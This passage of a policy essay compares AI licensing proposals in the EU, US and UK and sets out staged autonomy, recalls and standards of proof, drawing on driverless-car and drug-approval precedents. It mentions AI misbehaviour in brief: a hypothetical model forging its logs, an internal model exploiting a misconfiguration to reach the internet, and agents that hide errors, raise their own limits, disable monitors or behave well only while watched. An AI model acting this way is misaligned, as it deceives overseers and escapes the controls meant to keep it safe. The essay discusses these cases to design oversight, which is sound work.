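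The EU's maximum fine for a model developer is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $2 billion in revenue, that is about $60 million, compared with New York's $1 million for a first violation. The EU makes developers gather evidence before release and backs this with much larger fines, but it still trusts them to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

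### Permission without a licensing law

The United States has developed something close to an approval process without a statute. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government before its planned launch. Officials asked for a limited preview, so OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who was taking part. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

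OpenAI wasn't formally required to agree, because the June executive order made reviews voluntary. But Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says the White House ultimately decides on releases through executive orders and export controls, and calls this system ad hoc. A developer in OpenAI's position doesn't know what standard it has to meet, how long the review will last or where to appeal. The public doesn't know either, so outsiders can't tell whether officials held GPT-5.6 back for a good reason or cleared it too early.

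### Four American proposals

In the first week of December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced models, and an advocacy group published a fourth proposal. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

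| Proposal | Who tests | What the government does | When the check comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approves each advanced model | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can block a model | Before internal or external deployment |
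| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Depends on the verifiers and on officials stepping in |
| AI Threat Prevention Act (Future of Life Institute) | Independent testers | Bans the most dangerous systems | Before use or deployment |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It goes furthest in most respects, since government staff would do the testing and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But the MONITOR Act is more precautionary about release, because its licensing system would keep a model off the market until an official approves it. Under the SAFE AI Act as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a model that meets the standards can be released unless the Commerce Secretary blocks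 it. If the Secretary is busy, undecided or on good terms with the company, the same log-forging model could be released under the SAFE AI Act but kept off the market under the MONITOR Act.

The aim of the SAFE AI Act is that safety "never depends on a company's promise", Rep. Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could by then match today's models with about a fifteenth of the computing power. Any threshold written into the bill now would therefore be badly out of date when those measures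 took effect.

The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version narrowed this to three functions, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and none of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. The July version also set a much higher penalty than the states do, up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). At the maximum penalty, a company that hid an incident to avoid a delay that would cost $40 million would owe more than it had saved after 40 days, if the incident was eventually discovered.

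The fourth proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, combines testing with outright bans. A ban makes sense for a system so dangerous that no realistic evidence could justify allowing it. The ban must also define very clearly which systems it covers, because developers can't make a banned system legal with better tests.

The history of state bills isn't encouraging for any of these three bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed to gain traction, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none. Still, in September a coalition led by groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that the government, not the companies, must set binding standards. Three months later, one of the bills would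 have the government set such standards.

### Britain's missing powers

The United Kingdom has some of the best government testers but little power over the models they test. In a May 2026 Commons debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government's speaker praised the AI Security Institute as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic's Mythos. But the companies cooperate voluntarily, and the institute can't stop a release. In November, a House of Commons committee published a report on AI safety and security, *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689).

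Britain could make its system precautionary with the power to demand evidence before a release and the power to stop one. Neither is much use alone. If the institute received the forged logs but couldn't stop the release, it could only ask the developer to wait. Without a right to the logs, ministers would probably never learn that they had a reason to stop it. The power to stop a release would also apply only in Britain, so a developer that disagreed could launch everywhere else.

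### Checking before internal deployment

A review at public release would have come too late for the forged logs, because the developer's engineers were already using the model to write code. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and during that time the model may have access to the company's software, its security systems and the training of its successor. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet. Rules triggered by public release would not have applied to it. The AI Act has a similar gap, since most of its duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer puts a model on the market.

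A release check can even reduce outside scrutiny of the most capable models. If selling a model requires a year of reviews and using it in-house requires none, a company has a reason to keep its best models to itself.

The mildest way for a regulator to step in earlier is to make developers give notice of large training runs. The EU's two-week rule comes close to this, because it applies as soon as a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold. The regulator learns that a model is coming and has time to find testers, but it gets no evidence about safety, because the model doesn't exist yet.

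Requiring evaluation before internal use is a stronger rule. The SAFE AI Act would require it, and the coalition that wrote to the Senate wants more examination of models before companies deploy them internally. But testing a model is itself a way of using it, so the law would have to separate running the model in a sealed environment, which should need no permission, from letting it change the company's code or run experiments. The log-forging model could have run in a sealed environment without permission. It would have needed approval before it worked on real code, and a second approval before it did so without an engineer checking each change.

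Lorica likes the idea of evaluating internal models before they help build their successors, but asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies deploy a model publicly for three to nine months before using it for internal research. Public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a lab's training systems. It also seems backwards to expose the public to a model to find out whether it is safe for its own makers.

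### Speed limits

Pacing proposals would control how fast models improve, as well as which ones a company may use. Their main target is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems speeds up the development of the next. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a response to the statement, would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how far AI systems research and develop new models on their own.

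Amodei's outline for legislation includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and, as a separate principle, pacing the frontier as a whole. He rejects a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The SAFE AI Act contains the most concrete version of the idea of limiting speed. Under the Act, CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, and could require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

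A limit on inputs is easier to enforce, but it doesn't control the gains from better algorithms. Suppose the law lets a company double its training computing power each year. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, the company's effective computing power would grow twelvefold. To hold that growth to a doubling, the company would have to cut its computing power by two-thirds every year, which any company would resist. If AI speeds up research on algorithms, the cut would have to be even larger.

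A limit on capabilities controls the right thing but is hard to measure. Anthropic's critics already dispute whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research, and far more money would depend on the answer if the law set a limit. A developer learns how capable a model is only after training it, so a speed limit on capabilities would mostly work by making the company hold back a finished model. A rule about human oversight may be more practical, because an inspector can check whether a person approved each change to the training code. But that person might have barely looked at the change, like a clerk who approves 600 payments a day.

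### Releasing the weights

A regulator that approves a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, can impose new restrictions later. It can order the developer to add a filter, cut off a dangerous customer or switch the model off. These orders don't work after the developer publishes the weights, because users can remove the filters and nobody monitors what they do. The Commission has the power to order a recall, but a recall can't remove the copies on thousands of private machines.

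The standard of proof should be stricter for a model that anyone can download than for one that the developer hosts and can withdraw quickly. Suppose a safe model would bring a benefit of 10, while a harmful one would do damage of 5 if hosted and 50 if downloadable. Release has a positive expected value as long as the chance of harm is below 10/(10 + damage), which is 67% for the hosted model and 17% for the downloadable one. The same test results could easily justify hosting a model but not releasing its weights.

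The regulator should also test published weights differently from hosted models. Safeguards count in favour of a hosted model, but for published weights the regulator should judge what the model can do after a skilled user has removed the safeguards and trained it further on dangerous material. It also has to allow for later improvements in the tools people use with the model, because it can't recall the weights once they are published.

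Rules should account for the advantages of open release. Researchers can examine the model, small companies can build on it without depending on a large one, and customers can keep their data on their own systems. The extra danger may also be small if an equally capable model is already available for download, so a regulator should compare the new model with those people already have. If it is clearly more capable than those already available, the developer could host it for six months or a year first and publish the weights if its record is good. The delay has drawbacks, but the hosting period is the last chance to act on what people learn about the model.

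### Objections to approval

The most immediate objection is that governments can't do the work. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue earns in less than three days. The *Washington Examiner* article says the government should license private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet, and Lorica expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. Under one proposed framework, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could ship them if it missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

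A levy on developers could pay for a larger agency, and a narrow law would give it fewer models to review. Private verifiers would help too, but they could have a conflict of interest if labs pay them. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the rating agencies that gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities. Anthropic's draft would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but an evaluator that fails a model may still lose the next contract unless the regulator assigns the evaluators. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing company, with independent standards and long experience of how products fail.

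Approval also takes time, and people who would have benefited from the model have to wait. How long they wait depends on when the review starts. If a developer tests a model for six weeks and the regulator then takes eight, the release is eight weeks late, but if both start together, it is only two weeks late. Evaluators who already work inside the company could save more time. Updates are harder to handle, since nobody can review a model again every week. The July FRONTIER Act called for a new transparency report only when a developer deployed a new or "substantially modified" model. Licensing could use the same threshold, but developers would then have good reason to call every change minor, so somebody would need to check a sample of those changes.

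Lorica thinks some of the triggers are too vague to enforce. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline counts as recursive self-improvement, and what happens if the agent also runs the experiments and picks the best results. This vagueness is a serious problem for a ban because companies need to understand a rule to obey it. The Institute for Security and Technology gives a precedent from cybersecurity, where there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them. The best response is to replace the abstract term with something an inspector can see, such as whether an AI system can start a training run without a person's approval. Such a rule will miss some cases, but an agency can update it faster than Congress can, and an emergency power can cover the worst gaps in the meantime.

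Foreign developers are harder to regulate. A country can require any company to get permission before selling in its market, and the AI Act already applies to foreign companies in this way. Few large developers would give up the EU or the United States to avoid a review. But a regulator can't use market access to control a foreign lab that publishes its weights or uses its models only in-house. Strict rules at home could then mean that the most dangerous work happens abroad. Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on it, and the US and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, which would fall far short of a common rule. Until there is a common rule, the risk that dangerous work happens abroad is a strong objection to limits that substantially slow domestic research, but a much weaker objection to tests that take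 a few weeks.

A licence also gives power to whoever grants it. An administration could delay a company that had criticised it or quickly clear a friendly one. Large companies could help write standards that only they can afford to meet. But the GPT-5.6 launch suggests governments can acquire much the same power without a licensing law. A statute could at least require officials to publish the standard, meet a deadline, give reasons for a refusal and defend them in court. It could limit large companies' advantage by covering only the most capable models and charging fees in proportion to revenue. It would do less to restrain a government that wanted to use the strongest models itself, because the officials deciding whether to allow a public release might also be the model's first customers.

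## Granting and withdrawing autonomy in stages

A regulator can grant a system autonomy in stages, letting it do a little at first, watching how it performs, and letting it do more if the results are good. This approach starts as precaution, because the system has almost no freedom to act until there is evidence about it, and relies more on trust as the evidence grows. A company can use the same method to decide how much to let its own agents do.

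The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes human oversight among ten principles for managing AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that people make decisions at set points, because nobody can approve every action in a long chain. These points are chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Singapore's government gives four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries that the user has set. An agent that proves reliable then needs fewer approvals.

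### Four stages for one agent

In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) describe four stages modelled on automated driving. The agent first gives advice, then shares the work with people, then acts independently within narrow limits, and finally does so under rules that people set and audit. They argue that evidence of safety and predictability must justify each step.

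The table applies this idea to the invoice agent, with illustrative numbers. A serious error is any attempt to send more than €100 to the wrong account, even if a clerk catches it.

| Stage | Entry test | Limits | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests payments | 300 test invoices in a row without a serious error | No access to the bank account | 4 serious errors in 100 suggestions |
| Pays with approval | 3,000 suggestions in a row without one | A clerk approves every payment | 4 in 1,000 payments |
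| Pays under monitoring | 30,000 approved payments in a row without one | Up to €1,000 to known payees, and the bank holds each payment for a day so that a clerk can cancel it | 4 in 10,000 payments |
| Pays alone | 300,000 monitored payments in a row without one | Up to €5,000 to known payees, and clerks check a random 1% afterwards | 4 in 100,000 payments |

An agent that meets an exit condition goes back one stage, or out of use if it was only making suggestions. The condition is four errors because a single error is weak evidence that an agent has become worse. At 600 payments a day, an agent that averages one serious error per 100,000 payments will make about two a year. If each error led to a demotion, the agent would be demoted about twice a year even though it was performing as well as its stage requires. It would make four or more errors in 100,000 payments only about 2% of the time.

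If the agent hides an error, raises its own spending limit or switches off a monitor, it should immediately go back to only making suggestions, because its good record may be false.

The limits also let the agent gain autonomy without putting more money at risk. With a €1,000 limit and an error rate below 1 in 10,000, an agent making 600 payments a day would lose at most €60 a day on average. With a €5,000 limit and an error rate below 1 in 100,000, it would lose at most €30.

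The approval stage is less safe than it looks because clerks stop reading what they approve. Bengio and colleagues cite warnings about this from Anthropic and Perplexity. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this weakness by tiring reviewers or showing them harmless-looking summaries. A company could measure the problem by adding forged invoices to the queue and counting how many the clerks approve.

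People must be able to stop the agent at every stage. Bengio and colleagues want the controls kept outside the agent's reach, with options short of shutdown, such as slowing the agent, pausing it or cutting off one tool. They also want ways to reverse what the agent has done, which is the purpose of the bank's one-day hold.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, since an agent with any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time:

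(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. One office making 600 payments a day would need nearly 14 years, but a thousand offices using the same agent would need five days. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* if the agent fails once and about 6.3/*n* if it fails twice.

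Requiring three million trials without a failure will hold back many agents that meet the regulator's standard. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 28 million. A fairer rule would allow one failure in 4.7 million trials, which supports the same conclusion about the failure rate.

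### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the same agent will keep doing the same kind of task under the same conditions. Strictly speaking, *n* returns to zero whenever the developer updates the model. With weekly updates, an office that makes 600 payments a day, seven days a week, could never show a rate below about 1 in 1,400 for the current version. After a minor update, the old record should still count for something, but there is no way to tell from the record how much. The developer can recover some of the evidence by running old invoices through the new version and comparing the results.

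New tasks cause a similar problem. If 1% of three million clean payments were in foreign currencies, the agent has made only 30,000 clean foreign-currency payments, and the bound for those is 1 in 10,000. A company that opened an office abroad would be relying on this weaker bound.

Even a huge record can be misleading about rare events, because trials are often not independent. Three million payments made in one month can't reveal a flaw that appears only when companies close their annual accounts. If a fraudster finds a trick that works on one copy of the agent, it will probably work on all of them. The number of different situations matters more than the number of payments. The bound also covers only how often the agent fails, and one failure might cost €200 or €2 million.

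Undetected failures weaken the record too. If clerks notice only half of the serious errors, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*.

The hardest case is an agent that behaves well because people are watching, since more trials don't help. Every payment in the monitoring stage is observed, and promotion removes much of that observation. Unpredictable checks after promotion help because the agent can't tell which payments it could misdirect without being caught. Bengio and colleagues leave this danger out of their ten principles, which address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning but not agents that work as engineered and pursue the wrong goals.

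### Driverless cars as a precedent

California already grants autonomy to vehicles in stages. Under rules its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles in each testing stage and heavy trucks 500,000, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

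The company must also submit a safety case that covers at least 14 areas. Before a commercial launch, the DMV must find that the cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) points out that the rules don't define this term. Seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, require a modified permit, with more test miles and an updated safety case. This is a sensible way to handle changed systems and new tasks, and AI regulators could copy it.

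The required mileage is weak evidence of safety by itself. A car that drove 50,000 miles without an injury crash would have shown only that its rate was below 60 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers have about 3.8 per million miles in the areas where the robotaxi company Waymo operates, so a car 15 times as dangerous could still complete 50,000 miles without one. The test miles can expose crude faults, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case to assess other risks.

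Much longer tests would not solve this. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they matched the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the 3/*n* rule. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

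By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It could do so only because regulators let it carry passengers long before anyone had that much evidence. Waymo publishes these comparisons with human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
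| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It estimates human drivers' crash rates from police records and mileage in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, it raises the human rate for injury crashes. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

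The figure for serious injuries rests on only about 3 crashes, when human drivers would have had about 58. But chance is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the 95% upper bound on the expected number of crashes is 7.8, which would still be a reduction of about 87%.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. The other limitations matter more. The comparison group includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would set a higher standard. Waymo also combines results from many versions of its software, which could make a recent decline in safety hard to see. It has driven too few miles to compare deaths, and too few freeway miles to include freeways in the analysis.

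The lack of freeway data became important in November 2026, when California barred Waymo's cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The DMV said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said that it knew of no collisions or injuries from the problem with closed lanes. Its record on city streets was excellent evidence of how its cars drove there, but not of how they would handle a closed freeway lane.

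### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a product, limited in time and scale. Britain's financial regulator popularised the term in 2016, and a trial typically lasts about six months. The regulator may relax some rules for the participants while it watches the results. When the trial ends, it can allow, restrict or refuse wider use.

Kaivanto's threshold model helps explain why this can work. Suppose that releasing the invoice agent to a million customers would do €300 million of damage if it proved harmful, while refusing a harmless agent would cost €1 million. With the weak test used earlier, that 300-to-1 ratio is high enough for a red light. A trial with 1% of the customers would put only €3 million at risk. Refusing the trial would lose €10,000 in direct benefits, plus lessons that might be worth €500,000. A missed harm would then be only about six times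 as bad as a false alarm, so the light would be amber. Without those lessons, the harm and the benefits would shrink together and the ratio would still be 300 to 1, so a sandbox is worth having only if people learn something from it.

They would learn a lot about the invoice agent. If 10,000 customers each made ten payments a day for 125 working days, the trial would produce 12.5 million payments. If none failed, they could infer that the failure rate was below about one in four million, subject to all the weaknesses above.

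Sandboxes suit general-purpose models less well, as Kaivanto argues, because these models have open-ended uses. The offices that join a supervised trial are also mostly honest and careful, while a criminal who wants help with malware will wait for the public release. Six months without an incident in a trial would therefore be weak evidence that people will not misuse the model after release. Britain's AI Airlock largely avoids these problems by testing only AI medical devices for the National Health Service.

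### Taking autonomy away

Staged permission depends on the regulator's ability to withdraw it. California had to withdraw permission in 2023 from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

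The DMV wrote that the video Cruise showed officials the next day ended at the car's first stop, and that Cruise did not tell them the car had moved again. The DMV found out from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing.

The order gives two reasons. The car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely after hitting someone, and the company's omission made it harder for the DMV to judge the danger. New software might fix the car's behaviour, but it would give the DMV no reason to believe Cruise's next account of a crash. To restore that trust, Cruise would have needed to give officials something like direct access to its raw footage. A regulator that depends on the company to report its own failures may never learn that an exit condition has been met.

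Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), so in effect it went back to the first stage. It could demand a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime, which seems right when the danger is to people on the street.

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes a general method for escalating penalties. Its enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the base and rises through warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and licence suspension to permanent loss of the licence. A regulator starts near the bottom, moves up if the company doesn't respond, and moves back down when it cooperates. Most cases should end with persuasion, which works partly because companies know that harsher penalties are available. A regulator that can only revoke a licence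 or do nothing will often do nothing, and companies will expect that.

California's 2026 rules added several intermediate measures. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather. The freeway ban on Waymo is a restriction of this kind, which dealt with the known danger while allowing the cars to keep driving on the city streets where their record was good.

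The pyramid works less well when an honest company has a dangerous system. Cooperation is a good reason to reduce a fine, but it doesn't make a faulty agent safe. A regulator should therefore restrict the system according to how dangerous it is, immediately if necessary, and use the pyramid to decide how to treat the company. Starting with persuasion would be reckless if the next failure could kill thousands of people. If the developer has published the model's weights, the regulator can't withdraw the model, though it can still punish the company.

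### Recalls and the return of trust

A software recall often means an update, and the product may stay in use. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 over problems with closed lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

An earlier recall shows why regulators need to check the repair. In 2025 Waymo updated its software because its cars had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said every car had the update. This suggests that the repair was incomplete,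 although the update may still have helped, since the cars may have driven many more miles after it than before.

The 3/*n* rule gives a rough estimate of how much testing a repair needs. If a company stages 300 encounters with a stopped bus and its cars stop every time, the failure rate is probably below 1%. But a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a day could still pass up to ten of them illegally. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a failure, and most would have to be simulated. Until then, the regulator could order the cars to avoid roads near schools at the start and end of the school day.

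### Why rules tighten and loosen at different speeds

A good reason to withdraw autonomy faster than it is granted is that one failure can be much stronger evidence than one success. If an agent is claimed to fail once in a million trials, a failure in the first 1,000 is strong evidence against that claim, while one more success adds almost no support for it. After that failure, the agent would need a total of about 4.7 million trials with no further failures to support the claim.

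Politics can make the difference larger than the evidence justifies, because officials may get more blame for a crash than for a delay. The DMV suspended Cruise 11 days after it received the full video, and set no end date. Loosening a rule can also provoke organised opposition. When California opened its roads to driverless heavy trucks in 2026, the Teamsters union promised to sue.

Companies often face internal pressure to give agents more autonomy. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, though they also interrupt them more often. The interruptions are reassuring, but autonomy can still grow through hundreds of small decisions that nobody checks against an entry test. It can also be hard to withdraw. If 100,000 offices had no way to pay their bills without an agent, a regulator would hesitate to suspend it even after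 a serious failure. An exit condition is therefore believable only if customers keep a fallback.

Regulators and companies can reduce both problems by setting the conditions for promotion and demotion before anything goes wrong. Expiry dates would help too. A permission could lapse after two years unless the company shows that the system's record still covers its current version and uses. A minor restriction, such as a lower payment limit, could lapse after six months unless the regulator gives reasons to renew it. A full suspension should not expire automatically, because time alone doesn't repair a system. But the regulator should tell the company what evidence would end the suspension, and answer within a fixed time after the company supplies it.

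## What misplaced precaution and misplaced trust have cost

Regulators have little evidence about the harm AI rules do or prevent, so advocates of precaution and advocates of trust both cite cases from older industries. The evidence that precaution was excessive consists mostly of statistical estimates of deaths that nobody noticed at the time, while the evidence that trust was excessive comes mostly from investigations of known disasters. Neither kind of evidence shows how often regulators get the balance right.

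### Drug approval

The FDA normally wants a clinical trial in which a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of looking effective. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) tests whether that standard suits 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

They looked for the trial that would do the least expected harm to patients. Their method resembles the threshold formula, but with the labels swapped. They call approving a useless drug a type I error, whereas here it counts as a missed harm, and rejecting an effective drug counts as a false alarm.

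In the working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set the harm from side effects at 0.07 per patient for every drug, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. The harm from rejecting an effective drug depends on how severe the disease is with existing treatments. To measure severity, they add deaths to years lived with disability and divide by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. They also count harm to patients during the trial and assume half of all tested drugs work.

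| Disease | Severity | Best limit on a useless drug's chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 1.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% |

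The 2.5% standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the last five in the table. All five have a severity below 0.07, so by this measure the side effects of a useless drug are worse than going without an effective one. The published version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

The averages combine patients at very different stages of a disease. Breast cancer scores low because millions of people are living with it, but a patient in its final stage has more in common with a lung cancer patient than with most of them. The finding that the standard is sometimes too lenient also assumes that a drug has to pass only one trial, but the FDA has often asked for two. A useless drug would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both, which is a stricter limit than the study found best for any disease.

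The main dispute is about the assumption that half of all drugs work. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, Montazerhodjat and Lo's best limit would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. If only 10% worked and the trial stayed the same size, their formula would give about 8.5%. That is still more lenient than 2.5%, so the conclusion about pancreatic cancer is fairly robust. But the model leaves out the possibility that a lenient standard could encourage companies to submit more useless drugs.

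The FDA has moved part of the way towards this approach. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) explains that the agency published guidance on Bayesian methods for medical devices in 2010 but not for drugs until now. These methods combine a trial's data with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works. The FDA's draft guidance covers their use as the main analysis in drug trials. The agency must still decide how high that chance should be, which depends on the disease.

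A single standard of proof for all AI would probably make the same mistake, being too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. A diagnostic system for patients with no other option should have to meet a lower standard than an agent that pays invoices slightly faster than a clerk. However, AI regulators have no data comparable to the health statistics used in this study, so they would have to guess many of the inputs to a similar calculation.

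### Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, all of Japan's nuclear plants shut down. Utilities burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many deaths the higher prices caused.

The price rises were useful for research because the shutdown caused them, rather than changes in the weather or in people's health. Prices also rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. The researchers found that higher prices led people to use less electricity, which raised the death rate in very cold weather.

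Neidell and colleagues attributed about 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 to higher electricity prices in 21 large cities, which had 28% of Japan's population. For the Fukushima accident, they cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, or 1,362 in all. That is more than the deaths in the 21 cities, so the price rises caused more deaths than the accident only if enough people also died elsewhere in the country. If the cities are representative, the national total is about 4,600.

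That comparison doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing reactors after the 2011 accident could only prevent later ones. If the shutdown caused about 1,150 deaths a year, it would have saved lives overall only if it had at least about an 84% chance each year of preventing an accident as deadly as Fukushima. For an accident ten times as deadly, the chance would still have to be at least about 8%. Judged by deaths alone, a shutdown lasting years looks hard to defend.

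One good reply is that a nuclear accident does other damage, such as forcing more than 100,000 people from their homes, and that the pause gave Japan time to write stricter safety rules. Another is that the government could have subsidised heating, which would have prevented some of the deaths without restarting any reactors. But the evacuation was a precaution too, so excessive caution may also have caused some of the deaths counted against the accident.

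If a regulator suspended an AI agent that thousands of hospitals used to schedule staff, the harm would depend on whether the hospitals still had another way to do it. Patients might wait slightly longer in many places, and nobody would record the suspension as a cause of any resulting deaths.

### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, compares policies that would allow driverless cars on the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

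No country had enough driverless cars for a statistical study, so Kalra and Groves modeled 500 scenarios for how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the earlier release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In every combination of conditions they explored, the earlier release saved more lives in the long term than waiting.

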